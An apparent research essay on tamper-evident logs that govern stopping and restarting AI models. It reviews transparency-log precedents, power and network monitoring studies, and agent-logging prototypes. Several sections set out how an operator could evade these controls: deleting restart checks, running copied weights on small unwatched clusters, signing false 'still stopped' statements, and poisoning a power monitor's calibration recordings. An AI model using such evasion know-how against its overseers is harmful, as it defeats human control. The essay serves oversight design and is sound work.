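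**Sequence numbers** stop an attacker from replaying a recorded restart command after a later stop. Each key has its own sequence, and the servers reject any number no higher than the last one they accepted from that key. Monitors can also use the numbers to detect missing commands, such as when K1's entries jump from 1 to 3. This check is useful when stops may take effect before anyone logs them.

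A restart command identifies **the stop being lifted** by the hash of the earlier stop command, because that command's position may differ from one log to another. If both the regulator and the company have stopped model A, lifting the company's stop must leave the regulator's in force.

**The committed reason** is a hash of the explanation together with a long random number. The hash commits the signer to the text without revealing it. Without the random number, an outsider could hash likely reasons until one matched. Once the signer publishes the text and the number, anyone can check them against the entry. A signer could refuse to publish, so the rules should set a deadline for publishing.

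A second entry could record what the servers did. Christian Munoz (2026) describes this approach for actions by AI systems in *Using SCITT-like transparency services for authority binding in AI decision records*. Munoz founded Keel, a company that publishes a specification for such records. Its records include one hash of the request from before approval takes effect and another from after dispatch, so a mismatch shows that the request was swapped. For a restart, this would show whether the AI company had approved one version of the model and started another. Munoz notes that the method does not defend against a split view.

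### The week under these rules

On Monday at 10:00 the head of safety signs the stop command. The servers check the signature and the sequence number, and model A stops answering within seconds. If the log is down until 10:40, the company submits the command then, still dated 10:00.

On Tuesday at 09:00 the head of safety adds the deputy's key. With a 72-hour wait, the key becomes valid on Friday at 09:00.

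At 22:00 on Tuesday the company tries to bring the model back quietly. Before they run it, the servers check that:

1. an approved key signed the restart command, and its sequence number is new
2. the command names the stop in force, and no other stop still applies
3. the inclusion proof is for exactly this command
4. the new tree head extends the one the servers stored
5. enough witnesses have signed the new tree head.

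The deputy's signature fails the first check. The head of safety's signature passes it, but the restart must then be logged, and anyone who reads the log that night will see it. Saturday's restart command for model B cannot be used either, because its scope is wrong.

On Thursday at 15:00 the head of safety signs the restart and the company submits it. If the log produces a tree head every five minutes and witnesses respond quickly, the model is running again by about 15:10. If the head of safety had been ill, the company would have had to wait until Friday for the deputy's key. A shorter waiting period would avoid this, but would give the others less time to object.

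The checks need a point in the software where they can block a restart. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, runs AI agents in isolated environments called sandboxes. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it issues fresh credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones. A company could make the release of fresh credentials depend on the proof of logging. This assumes the company has not removed the checks.

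### Clients that already refuse unlogged items

Browsers have the longest experience with logging requirements. Chrome's requirement covers certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to a US federal guide, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. A certificate authority may issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, but Chrome will not accept it. Chrome requires promises to log the certificate from two logs if it lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, and the logs must involve at least two operators. Since promises are enough, the entry need not be public when Chrome accepts the certificate.

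The programming language Go has a stricter client. Go developers download shared packages of code called modules, and a public log records a hash of each version. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed the client to reject a module if the log cannot supply its hash. Otherwise, an attacker could make any module look genuine by blocking the log. The client also stores the latest tree head and fails the build if a later one is inconsistent with it. According to the Go project, its tools have used the log by default since version 1.13.

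Go lets users exempt certain modules from the log check or switch it off, and companies need these exceptions for their private code. But for the toolchain, the programs that build everything else, Go's source code requires the lookup even when the user has switched the log off. A stop log would also need to require an entry for every restart, because an exemption for "internal testing" would cover many of the restarts that a company might want to keep quiet.

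A small programming error can undo such a check. Go (2026) disclosed that its client accepted a successful reply as proof even when it contained no entry for the module. A malicious server between the user and the log could not forge a signed hash, but it could send an empty reply or one about an unrelated module. Versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3 fixed the flaw. The third check on the restart list guards against the same mistake by requiring that the proof be for exactly this command.

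Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that runs AI models for users' devices and applies log-then-act to its servers. Apple publishes a measurement of all the servers' software, in effect a hash, in a public log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose hardware can prove they run software listed in the log can read it. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if updates are available, so the hash comes first and the content later, as with a committed reason.

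This arrangement has an advantage over the restart rule because the check runs on the customer's device. Customers' software could also refuse to connect to a model with no logged restart. That would make it harder for a company to serve customers with a secretly restarted model, but it would not stop the company from restarting one for its own research.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Among web systems, the planned Merkle Tree Certificates are closest to the restart rule. Each certificate authority keeps its own log and signs the log's state. Outside parties called cosigners, such as witnesses, also sign it. Each certificate contains an inclusion proof.

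A standalone certificate includes the signatures and is available almost at once. A landmark-relative certificate omits them and relies on the browser already having a trusted hash for that part of the log, which the browser's maker distributes in advance. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of an authority that sets a new reference point, or landmark, every hour and issues certificates for seven days. A browser then stores at most 338 hashes for that authority, or 10,816 bytes. Ristić calls the standalone variant "slow" and the smaller landmark variant "fast", although the landmark variant typically arrives a couple of hours later.

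The standalone form would suit restarts, since the company wants the model running again within minutes. The landmark form could suit key changes, which have to wait anyway. The servers would accept a new key only under a root that the public had received some time before.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that these certificates cannot be issued without being included in a public tree, but this depends on the cosigners. Benjamin and colleagues warn that an authority could present a split view, or could publish the hashes and withhold some of the entries, in which case all the consistency proofs would still succeed. Witnesses do not prevent withholding, because they never need the entries. Preventing it requires a mirror, which is a cosigner that keeps and serves a full copy of the log.

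Chrome plans to require each standalone certificate to have a signature from the authority and one from a separately managed mirror, according to DeBlasio (2026) in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*. An earlier presentation on transparency.dev also listed two outside mirrors or a signature from Chrome itself as options. In Google's experiment with the network company Cloudflare, an ordinary certificate backs up each new one as a fail-safe. The first public deployment is due in early 2027.

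The design would let an AI company keep its own stop log, as long as an outsider mirrors it. This might settle who pays for the log. DeBlasio notes that the web has struggled for years to find enough logging capacity because operators have little incentive to provide it. Chrome will therefore expect certificate authorities, at least initially, to run mirrors that all the others can use. AI companies could likewise mirror one another's stop logs, and as rivals they would have a reason to check them closely.

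### A dishonest operator, a dishonest stop authority

A dishonest log operator cannot block a stop, because the servers do not wait for the log. But the operator can refuse to record the stop, and this can later block the restart, because a restart must name a logged stop. The company should therefore be able to submit the stop and the restart together to another log.

Witnesses' signatures make it difficult for the log operator to show different readers different versions of the log, but the operator could still hide a restart by withholding its entry. If the servers require a mirror's signature, a mirror must hold the entry before the model can run. Without a mirror, readers would at least know the position of the missing entry, and a regulator could treat it as a restart until someone produced it. The operator could also withhold the entry for a new key until the period for objecting had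 passed, so that period should begin when a mirror publishes the entry.

The log is weakest against a dishonest stop authority. An improper stop takes effect at once, and the authority can issue another as soon as the model returns. Each stop takes seconds and each restart takes minutes, so the authority can keep the model off almost all the time. Every attempt leaves an entry that the company can take to court as evidence, but no rule about the order of logging will bring the model back, and the log can't force an authority to sign a restart.

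The waiting period is more effective here, because an authority that tries to add an ally's key or remove a rival's power to stop has to do so publicly and wait for the change to take effect.

### Blocking restarts by disabling the log

Under the restart rule, anyone who can disable the log can keep a stopped model off, even though the log was meant to restrain the power to stop models. A competitor might obtain one stop on a pretext, or sign it with a stolen key, and then flood the log with traffic. The log can also fail without an attacker, as in the slowdown of August 2026. This is a serious objection to the rule when hospitals rely on the model.

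One reply is to use several logs. Suppose there are n logs, and servers accept a restart once it is in any k of them. An attacker then has to disable n − k + 1 logs to block a restart. If the public reads all n logs and there are no witnesses, k log operators have to collude to hide a restart. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) gives a 99% uptime target over 30 days for Chrome's tests, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime. The last column below uses that target and assumes that logs fail independently.

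| Logs required | Logs to disable to block a restart | Operators needed to hide a restart | Expected time per 30 days when restarts are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.2 hours |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 minutes |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 21 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 26 seconds |

Requiring all three logs gives lower availability than using a single log. Requiring three of five logs does well in every column, but someone has to run five logs. The times are optimistic because an attacker would target several logs at once, and logs on the same cloud service could fail together.

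Chrome used to require every certificate to be in at least one log run by Google, which made one company's logs indispensable. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, reports that Chrome dropped the rule from April 2022. The system should not depend on any single witness or mirror either. Under the Merkle Tree Certificates draft, an authority may request signatures from more cosigners than it needs and use the ones that arrive first.

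For Go, Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five independent servers vouch for each module by majority vote. They rejected this because it cost more and because an attacker who took over a majority would leave no trace. Their argument does not apply to using several logs, since each log leaves a public record. They chose a single log, but an outage disrupts Go's users less. Developers contact the log only when they add or update a module, so they can keep working with the modules they have.

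Using several logs also requires a list of which logs count, and the servers have to keep it up to date. Some phone apps that checked for logging used Chrome's list without permission and broke when it changed. Google has since frozen the copies that these apps receive and is adding two imitation logs whose private keys anyone can download. The apps will keep working, but any certificate can now pass their check without being logged. A company that could edit the list of stop logs could add its own log, so every change to the list should go through the same waiting period as a new key.

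Another reply is to set an expiry time, and Chrome again offers a precedent. It stops enforcing the logging rule if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, so that websites keep working when the browser cannot check them properly. The limit also lets a new log come into use after a fixed wait, because by then every browser that still enforces the rule has a list that includes the new log. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) explains that, before the 2022 rule change, Google also set Chrome versions older than 100 to stop enforcing the rule so that websites would not break.

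Copying this for restarts would be risky because the company controls the servers' network. If the servers could run the model without proof after failing to reach any log for 48 hours, the company could block access to the logs, wait two days and restart the model unlogged. Cox and Valsorda refused to let Go's client continue without an answer for the same reason.

It seems safer for the stop itself to expire. A stop signed by one key might lapse after seven days unless a second key holder renews it, and the public could see the expiry date in the log entry. An attacker with one stolen key could then block the model for at most a week per stop. However, a justified stop could also lapse because nobody renewed it. The servers also need a clock that the company cannot move forward, which witnesses could provide by signing the time.

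For a shorter outage, outsiders would have to confirm that the logs are down. A quorum of witnesses could do this by signing a statement that they cannot reach the logs. The servers would accept the statement in place of an inclusion proof, and the company would have to log the restart once the logs were back up. If the attacker has also disabled the witnesses, the model stays off until the stop expires.

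## Restarts that never reach the log

The rule that servers must check for proof of logging before they restart a model works only while the servers enforce it. The company can change the servers' software, so if it were willing to remove that check, it could restart a model without logging it.

In the mildest case, the company logs the restart but does not tell the regulator or the public. For example, it might submit a valid restart command for model A at 22:00 on Tuesday. If the log produces a tree head every five minutes, a program that watches for restart commands could alert a regulator or a journalist by about 22:10. The log is enough to reveal this restart, provided that somebody runs such a program.

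If the company doesn't submit a restart command to the log but its servers still require an inclusion proof, the restart fails. The attempt appears only in the company's internal records, so outsiders don't detect it, but they miss little because the model stays off. A rule could require the servers to report refused commands to a monitor, though engineers' mistakes would probably cause many of the reports.

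If the servers do not check for a logged restart command, only evidence from outside the log can expose a restart. Engineers can delete the check, or the company can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to machines that never had it. Model A then runs without a restart command, but the log's proofs still succeed and its last command for model A is still Monday's stop. A company determined to deceive a regulator would presumably bypass the check in one of these ways.

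### "Still stopped" statements

After Monday's stop, the log looks the same whether the company keeps the model off or restarts it without logging the restart. One remedy is to require regular statements. Every day at noon, a named officer signs a statement that model A has not run on any of the company's machines since Monday at 10:00, and submits it to the log. If no statement appears by 13:00, monitors treat the model as running until the company explains. A company that restarts the model on Tuesday at 22:00 must then either skip Wednesday's statement, which monitors notice within 15 hours of the restart, or sign a false one.

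Each statement should include the latest tree head. Nobody can predict a future tree head, so the officer cannot sign a month of statements in advance.

A proposed system for verifying AI treaties also treats missing messages as a warning. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes devices on a data centre's cables that send hashes of the traffic to an outside verifier. If the operator disabled the devices, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To avoid detection, the operator would have to make the devices send plausible false hashes, which is difficult because the verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. A false "still stopped" statement is much easier to produce because it requires only a key and an officer willing to use it.

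The statements can also remain true after a restart if their wording is too narrow. For example, "Not available to customers" is true even while the company's own researchers use the model. And if a script signs the statements, it may keep signing them after a restart, even if they have become false, without anyone having decided to lie.

### Sending the model a request

The easiest way for an outsider to check for a restart is to send the stopped model a question. A regulator could do this every minute from ordinary customer accounts, and would detect a restart for all customers almost at once. The test would miss the restarts a company is most likely to hide, such as those for a few chosen customers or for its own research. The company could also bring model A back under another name, and the tester would then have to recognise it from its answers.

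### Power draw

Machines use electricity no matter who uses them, so a power meter could in principle detect an internal restart. However, stopping a model does not necessarily stop its machines. Idle chips are expensive, so the company will probably use model A's servers for model B. A meter on those servers would show heavy use all week, whether or not model A had been restarted without a log entry.

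Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The operator in their model may choose the data, the number format and the clock speed, all of which change the energy that an operation needs. Their energy limit, as a share of the chip's declared capacity, is

β = h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + ΔP / (c × F)

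Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r₀ and r₁ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation. The least energy a hidden operation can use is c, ΔP is the uncertainty in the chip's idle power, and F is the chip's maximum number of operations per second. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the worst-case upper bound on hidden work was β = 1.16, with declared work taking 42% of capacity. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. In an actual run, one disguise hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

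With no declared work, h is zero and only the last term remains. An idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, and an allowance for meter error brings ΔP to 41.2 watts. The formula then gives 0.26 if every hidden operation uses as little energy as possible. The operations that use the least energy are multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. At the energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for real language-model layers, the result falls to about 0.05. A chip with no power supply leaves even less doubt, because any substantial power reading contradicts the claim that it is off. A regulator who wants a verifiable stop should therefore ask for named machines to be switched off.

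Other researchers use power and similar signals to identify what kind of work a chip is doing:

- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads.
- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that the chips report about themselves, such as temperature and memory use, on nine chip models.
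- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The detector learned only what declared work looks like, including idling, and flagged everything else.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole data centre. Their method looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results.

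| Study | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected for one disguise, at least 98% with an added test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

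These results are mostly about training. A company that secretly restarts a model for customers would be using it for inference (answering requests), possibly alongside other models that are allowed to run. Kimpson's declared work came from a single small model, so the experiment does not show whether the detector could distinguish one model's answers from another's.

The method works much better on machines that are supposed to be idle, because any activity contradicts the record. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idling. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, though the rate is based on a single alarm and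 could be well off. Investigators would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips becoming active at the same time.

### Monitors that fail silently

A monitor that raises no alarm may be broken. Kimpson showed this by spoiling the recordings that define normal work. One set of recordings trains the detector to recognize declared work, and another sets the alarm threshold. When the threshold set included idling but the training set did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also stayed quiet during declared work, just as a working monitor would.

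An operator can also cause this failure on purpose. Adding 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the monitor's threshold completely hid one type of disguised training. Someone relying on such a monitor could unknowingly sign a false "still stopped" statement.

Kimpson proposes running known training from time to time to see whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the one with the missing idle recordings flagged 0.17%. This test would not have exposed the 90-second trick, because ordinary training still set off the alarm. The test has to resemble the activity someone might hide. For a stopped model, the regulator could have the company run model A for a minute at an agreed time, with the restart and stop commands for that run in the log, and check that the monitor detects it.

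### Network traffic

A model that serves outside customers has to send its answers out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash all data entering or leaving the data centre. The operator keeps the data and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility that checks whether the declared work explains it.

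If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks find at least one 96% of the time, regardless of total traffic. A small unlogged restart is harder to catch. If model A produces one answer in every 100,000 and the company attributes it to model B, the same 3,200 checks have a 3% chance of finding one. Reaching 96% would take about 320,000 checks.

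The checks also depend on repeating a model's computation exactly, which is still difficult. The devices monitor only the data centre's outside connections, so they can detect results leaving but not the hidden work. Researchers who used model A inside the building and carried away what they learned would leave little trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers taps closer to the chips, which would capture more, but tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult.

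Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That estimate does not cover equipping a data centre. In Cankaya's wider design, the whole verification system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

### Signed hardware reports and inspectors

Chips could sign reports of what they are running, but the company controls the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator can fake or replay the readings that today's chips report, and Rahman and Tajdari obtain their results by assuming extra hardware that prevents this. Kimpson and colleagues write that outsiders would need monitoring firmware that can prove nobody has modified it, and that such firmware does not yet exist.

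Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that servers can prove which software they run by sending a signed report to users who trust the hardware's maker. A national regulator might accept such reports from a domestic company and learn from them that somebody had deleted the restart check. Cankaya does not expect rival governments to trust each other's chips, and so combines separate devices with guards, cameras and random inspections. Signed reports also cover only the machines that send them.

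On-site inspections can resolve much of this problem. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, operators would have to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. Continual monitoring, by inspectors or other approved methods, would then check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, likewise treat cutting a facility's power as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts.

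These are mostly plans for agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with AI rules in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort and new verification hardware. A regulator who wants to verify a stop in 2026 would have to rely mainly on test requests, power meters and site visits.

### Copies on other machines

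None of this equipment helps if model A is running in a building nobody is watching. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An automatic classifier they cite found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed every smaller one. A facility with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

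A hidden copy of a model serving a few users could be a thousand times too small for a satellite to find. Rahman and Tajdari ran DeepSeek-V3, a large model with public weights, on machines with at most eight data-centre chips. Tracing chip sales would not rule out a hidden copy either, because around a million AI chips worldwide are unaccounted for, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

Even for a very large site, satellite evidence can be slow and indirect. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The turbines began running in late 2025, and the researchers first detected their plume in data from December, using two-week averages. The plume was detectable only because emissions were far above the level expected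 under the site's permit. The researchers could tell from it that the power plant was running, but not which models the data centre was running.

A copy is therefore more likely to be exposed by a person, such as an employee who reports it or a customer who recognises the model's answers.

### The restart at Yongbyon

Nuclear inspectors have long checked that plants are off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) installs cameras and puts seals on equipment to show whether anyone has opened it. As Kimpson explains, an anomaly under nuclear safeguards starts an investigation rather than automatically counting as a violation, and AI monitors would need a similar procedure because many alarms will have innocent causes.

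North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor in 2007 under an international deal. In 2009 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, who removed their seals and switched off their cameras before leaving. Without access to the site, outsiders had to rely largely on satellite images to tell whether the reactor had restarted.

In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart its 5 MW reactor. On 11 September 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, reported that an image from 31 August showed steam rising from the building that houses the reactor's turbines and generators (*North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor*, 2013). 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) reported that an image from 19 September showed hot waste water flowing into the river.

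The IAEA was more cautious. On 28 November, 89 days after the steam image, its chief said only that the activity was "consistent with an effort to restart" the reactor, according to *IAEA*, a news summary by Seamons (2013). The caution was reasonable, because later images did not settle the question. *Increased Activity at the Yongbyon Nuclear Site*, from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), notes that images from November and December showed no steam, so ISIS analysts had to infer from discharged water that the reactor was being tested or was operating.

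The detection delay was at least eleven days, because the steam may have started before the satellite passed. Analysts detected a later restart faster. Liu and Bermudez (2017), in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, reported signs of preparation on 18 January and a plume, probably of warm water, on 22 January, and published before the end of the month. But an operator can hide such signs. In 2018 analysts saw steam and melted river ice but no discharge of cooling water, and 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2018) could not rule out that North Korea had extended the pipe to conceal a discharge.

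The observers of the 2013 Yongbyon restart had advantages that an AI regulator may lack. They knew where the reactor was, they expected the restart, and a reactor has to release a lot of heat. A data centre looks much the same from above when it switches some of its chips from model B to model A. Without access to the site, a regulator could easily take longer to detect a quiet restart of an AI model than the observers took at Yongbyon, and may never detect it.

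### When the log adds to outside evidence

Suppose a company issues a stop command for model A on Monday, but a customer receives an answer from the model on Tuesday at 23:00. Without a log, the company could reply that the stop had already ended or never covered that customer. If the company keeps a log, Monday's entry gives the scope of the stop, no restart command follows it, and on Wednesday at noon an officer signs a public statement that the model has not run since Monday. The customer's evidence contradicts the officer's statement, and the company has to explain the conflict.

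This works only if outsiders can test the claim. A power reading can contradict "the servers in hall 3 are switched off", but not "model A is stopped" if model B is using the same machines. "Still stopped" statements should therefore name the machines as well as the model, and state whether internal use counts as running.

The outside evidence also needs a reliable date. A screenshot a customer produces in October proves little about what happened on a Tuesday in June. If the customer had put a hash of the answer into a public log that night, the company could not claim that someone invented the answer later. The company could still deny that the answer came from model A, so similar answers from several customers, or a meter reading from the same hour, would strengthen the case.

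Finally, somebody has to collect evidence while the model is supposed to be off. If the company runs a copy of model A on eight chips in a rented room, and nobody who knows reports it, the log will contain a false statement for every day of the stop, and outsiders will have no way to challenge those statements.

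## Prototypes: tamper-evident logs built for AI agents

Existing tamper-evident logs for AI agents record events as small as a single tool call (an agent's request to run a command or send an email). A busy agent makes thousands of these calls, so the builders had to measure how fast their logs are and what gets lost. A log of stop and restart commands would record far fewer events, but it could lose entries in the same ways.

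### Four programs and what they record

PunkGo, Zhang's log of agents' actions on a personal computer, also records some human decisions. Whoever sets up an agent can require a person's approval for certain actions. When the agent attempts one, PunkGo logs the request, then the approval, rejection or timeout. These entries are probably the nearest thing to a stop command in any of the four programs, because they record an agent being made to wait for a person's decision. PunkGo signs its own tree heads, and the user can export part of the log with proofs for others to check.

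*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which checks each request against a written policy and returns its decision with a signed receipt. The operator's log keeps hashes of the request and some details about it, but not the prompt. A caller who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching log entry.

*Agent Flight Recorder* logs more about each action: the call the model proposed, the rule that allowed it, who approved it, what changed and four other fields. The operator can encrypt these details and later release the key for one event without exposing the others. The recorder sends a 32-byte hash for each batch of events to a blockchain in a signed transaction, and the public sees only that hash.

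*No Decision Without a Record* tests Oathpost, a program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Oathpost writes every decision to a hash chain in the operator's database and periodically signs a Merkle root over the new entries. An auditor can check an exported copy without access to the database.

Oathpost also has kill switches. An operator sets a flag in the database to stop an agent or a tool immediately, and the program checks the flags before each decision. The paper describes no log entry for setting or clearing a flag. An auditor would presumably see a run of refused calls and have to work out when the stop began and who ordered it.

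### Records lost in a crash

If a program replies before it saves the record, a crash in between loses the record of something that has already happened. Suppose the company's servers restart model A while the log entry is still only in the memory of the log's computer, and that computer loses power. Model A is then running with no restart command in the log, even though nobody cheated.

Waiting until the record is on disk avoids this but takes time. Beshane lets the caller choose, and each receipt records whether the program waited. On one Apple M4 Pro machine with four threads, receipts without the wait took a median of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting raised the median to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from 27,193 requests per second to about 242. Beshane's paper on an earlier version promised fast background logging, but the released code did not reproduce the paper's performance figures.

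Oathpost always saves the record before it answers. To test this, the experimenter sent it 30 requests a second and broke one thing at a time, for example by killing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk. The experimenter tested 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control, running each five times. A separate checker then compared the answers clients received with the log. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and the log contained each decision exactly once.

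The experimenter then set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, and killed it again. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, at least one in each. The hash chain still passed its checks each time, because a chain that loses only its newest entries is still valid. An outside copy of a tree head reveals such a loss only if it already covers the missing entries, and these decisions were made in the last moments before the crash.

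The faults also left entries for actions that may never have run. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after its client software's two-second timeout. A logged restart command likewise shows only that someone authorised the restart.

Oathpost blocks unrecorded actions only if the operator turns on a strict setting. By default, the client lets an action run when it gets no answer and notes the gap in a local file. In tests with the strict setting on, no call ran without a recorded permission.

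Oathpost usually recovered about a second after the fault ended, and always within five seconds. RuntimeGuard took just under a second to reopen, check and sort a log of 100,000 records. It discards a half-written last record, but does not open a log with a damaged record or a gap in its numbering.

A log can lose records without a crash if several programs write to it at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, studied a system in which separate components propose, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. The components write to a shared text file, which was complete when the system handled one action at a time but lost 9.66% of its records with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. Making writers take turns and wait for the disk ended the losses in further tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the file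 also skipped damaged lines without warning.

A stop log might run into this problem in an emergency, when a regulator, the company and an automatic safeguard could all submit stops within the same second.

### Speed, storage and price

| Program | Workload | Median time | Records per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | Scripted actions, one at a time | 0.7–1.3 ms | 390–450 |
| RuntimeGuard, waiting for the disk | Scripted requests, four threads | 16 ms | about 242 |
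| Agent Flight Recorder | 10,000 synthetic events | 0.05 ms | Not reported |
| Oathpost | Scripted requests, one customer | 28 ms | 58.5 |

The times are not directly comparable. Oathpost's time covers a whole decision, and saving the record takes about 45% of it. The Flight Recorder's time excludes the blockchain's response. Oathpost's throughput is the highest rate at which 99% of answers arrived within half a second.

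Any of these programs would be fast enough for a stop log. If the log received a hundred commands a day, Oathpost could record them all in under two seconds. In its worst test, which added half a second to every exchange with the database, Oathpost delivered 0.12 decisions per second, and at that rate a hundred entries would take about 14 minutes.

Storage needs are also small. The Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for an ordinary log, so a hundred commands a day would take up about 19 MB a year. PunkGo takes longer to produce an inclusion proof as its log grows, because it loads every hash each time. It needed 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 because filling the log took too long. A stop log with a hundred entries a day would take almost three years to reach 100,000.

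The cost of using a blockchain depends on how many events share a transaction. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network (a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum) and $6,885 on Ethereum. These figures combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees.

Batches of 100 would be too slow for a stop log. The invented company logged seven entries in about a week, so a batch would take about 14 weeks to fill, and until then outsiders would have nothing on the blockchain to compare with the latest entries. A separate transaction for each command would cost less than a quarter of a cent on the layer-2 network, or about $7 on Ethereum. Witnesses, monitors and staff would probably cost much more, and none of the benchmarks includes those costs.

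The Flight Recorder's builders also tested whether they could tamper with a log unnoticed. They edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed those made to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. That matters for a stop log, where the newest entry may be the restart that a company wants to hide. Adding a Merkle tree for each batch exposed these changes too. A second, conflicting version of the log still passed every check until the builders compared it with the hashes on the blockchain.

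These benchmarks provide no evidence on whether a log deters abuse. Scripts generated all the actions except 38 events replayed from real runs of a coding agent, and other scripts did the tampering. Nobody in the tests had to decide whether to abuse power while knowing that a log existed. Most of the tests also leave out the people whom a stop log is supposed to restrain. Oathpost's tests assume an honest operator, and neither RuntimeGuard nor PunkGo defends against someone with full control of the machine. In each case the builders tested their own program, mostly on a single computer.

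### SCITT and two draft standards

The IETF has published a general architecture for logs of signed statements as RFC 9943. It is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. As Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026) explain in *PALA-1*, it has three steps:

1. The producer signs a statement.
2. The producer registers the statement with an outside service that keeps an append-only log.
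3. The service returns a receipt that proves the registration.

In a stop log, each logged statement would be a stop or restart command. AGTP-LOG, Hood's draft for logging agents, uses SCITT receipts that contain an inclusion proof. If restart commands came with receipts in the same format, the company's servers could check the receipts directly.

AGTP-LOG comes closest to having the entries needed to log stop and restart commands. It requires a log to accept entries for the creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of an agent. The entries for a suspension or reinstatement give a reason and the agent's status before and after. They are public, and the platform that governs the agent signs them and runs the log.

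The order of logging is less suitable for restart commands. A platform must log an agent's creation first, because the agent's identity document must include the receipt. It logs a reinstatement only after completing it, so it could hide one by leaving out the entry, and the agent's identity document would still pass its checks. The creation rule also looks circular as written, because the entry must contain the agent's identifier, but that identifier is a hash of a document that includes the entry's receipt. Hood leaves the rules for witnesses and for replacing the log's signing key to a later version.

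PALA-1 is a record format for robots and other devices that cannot reach an outside witness or spare the power to sign every record. Its records form a hash chain that an auditor can check without a key and without reading the contents. The device writes a special record each time it starts up, linked to the last record before the shutdown.

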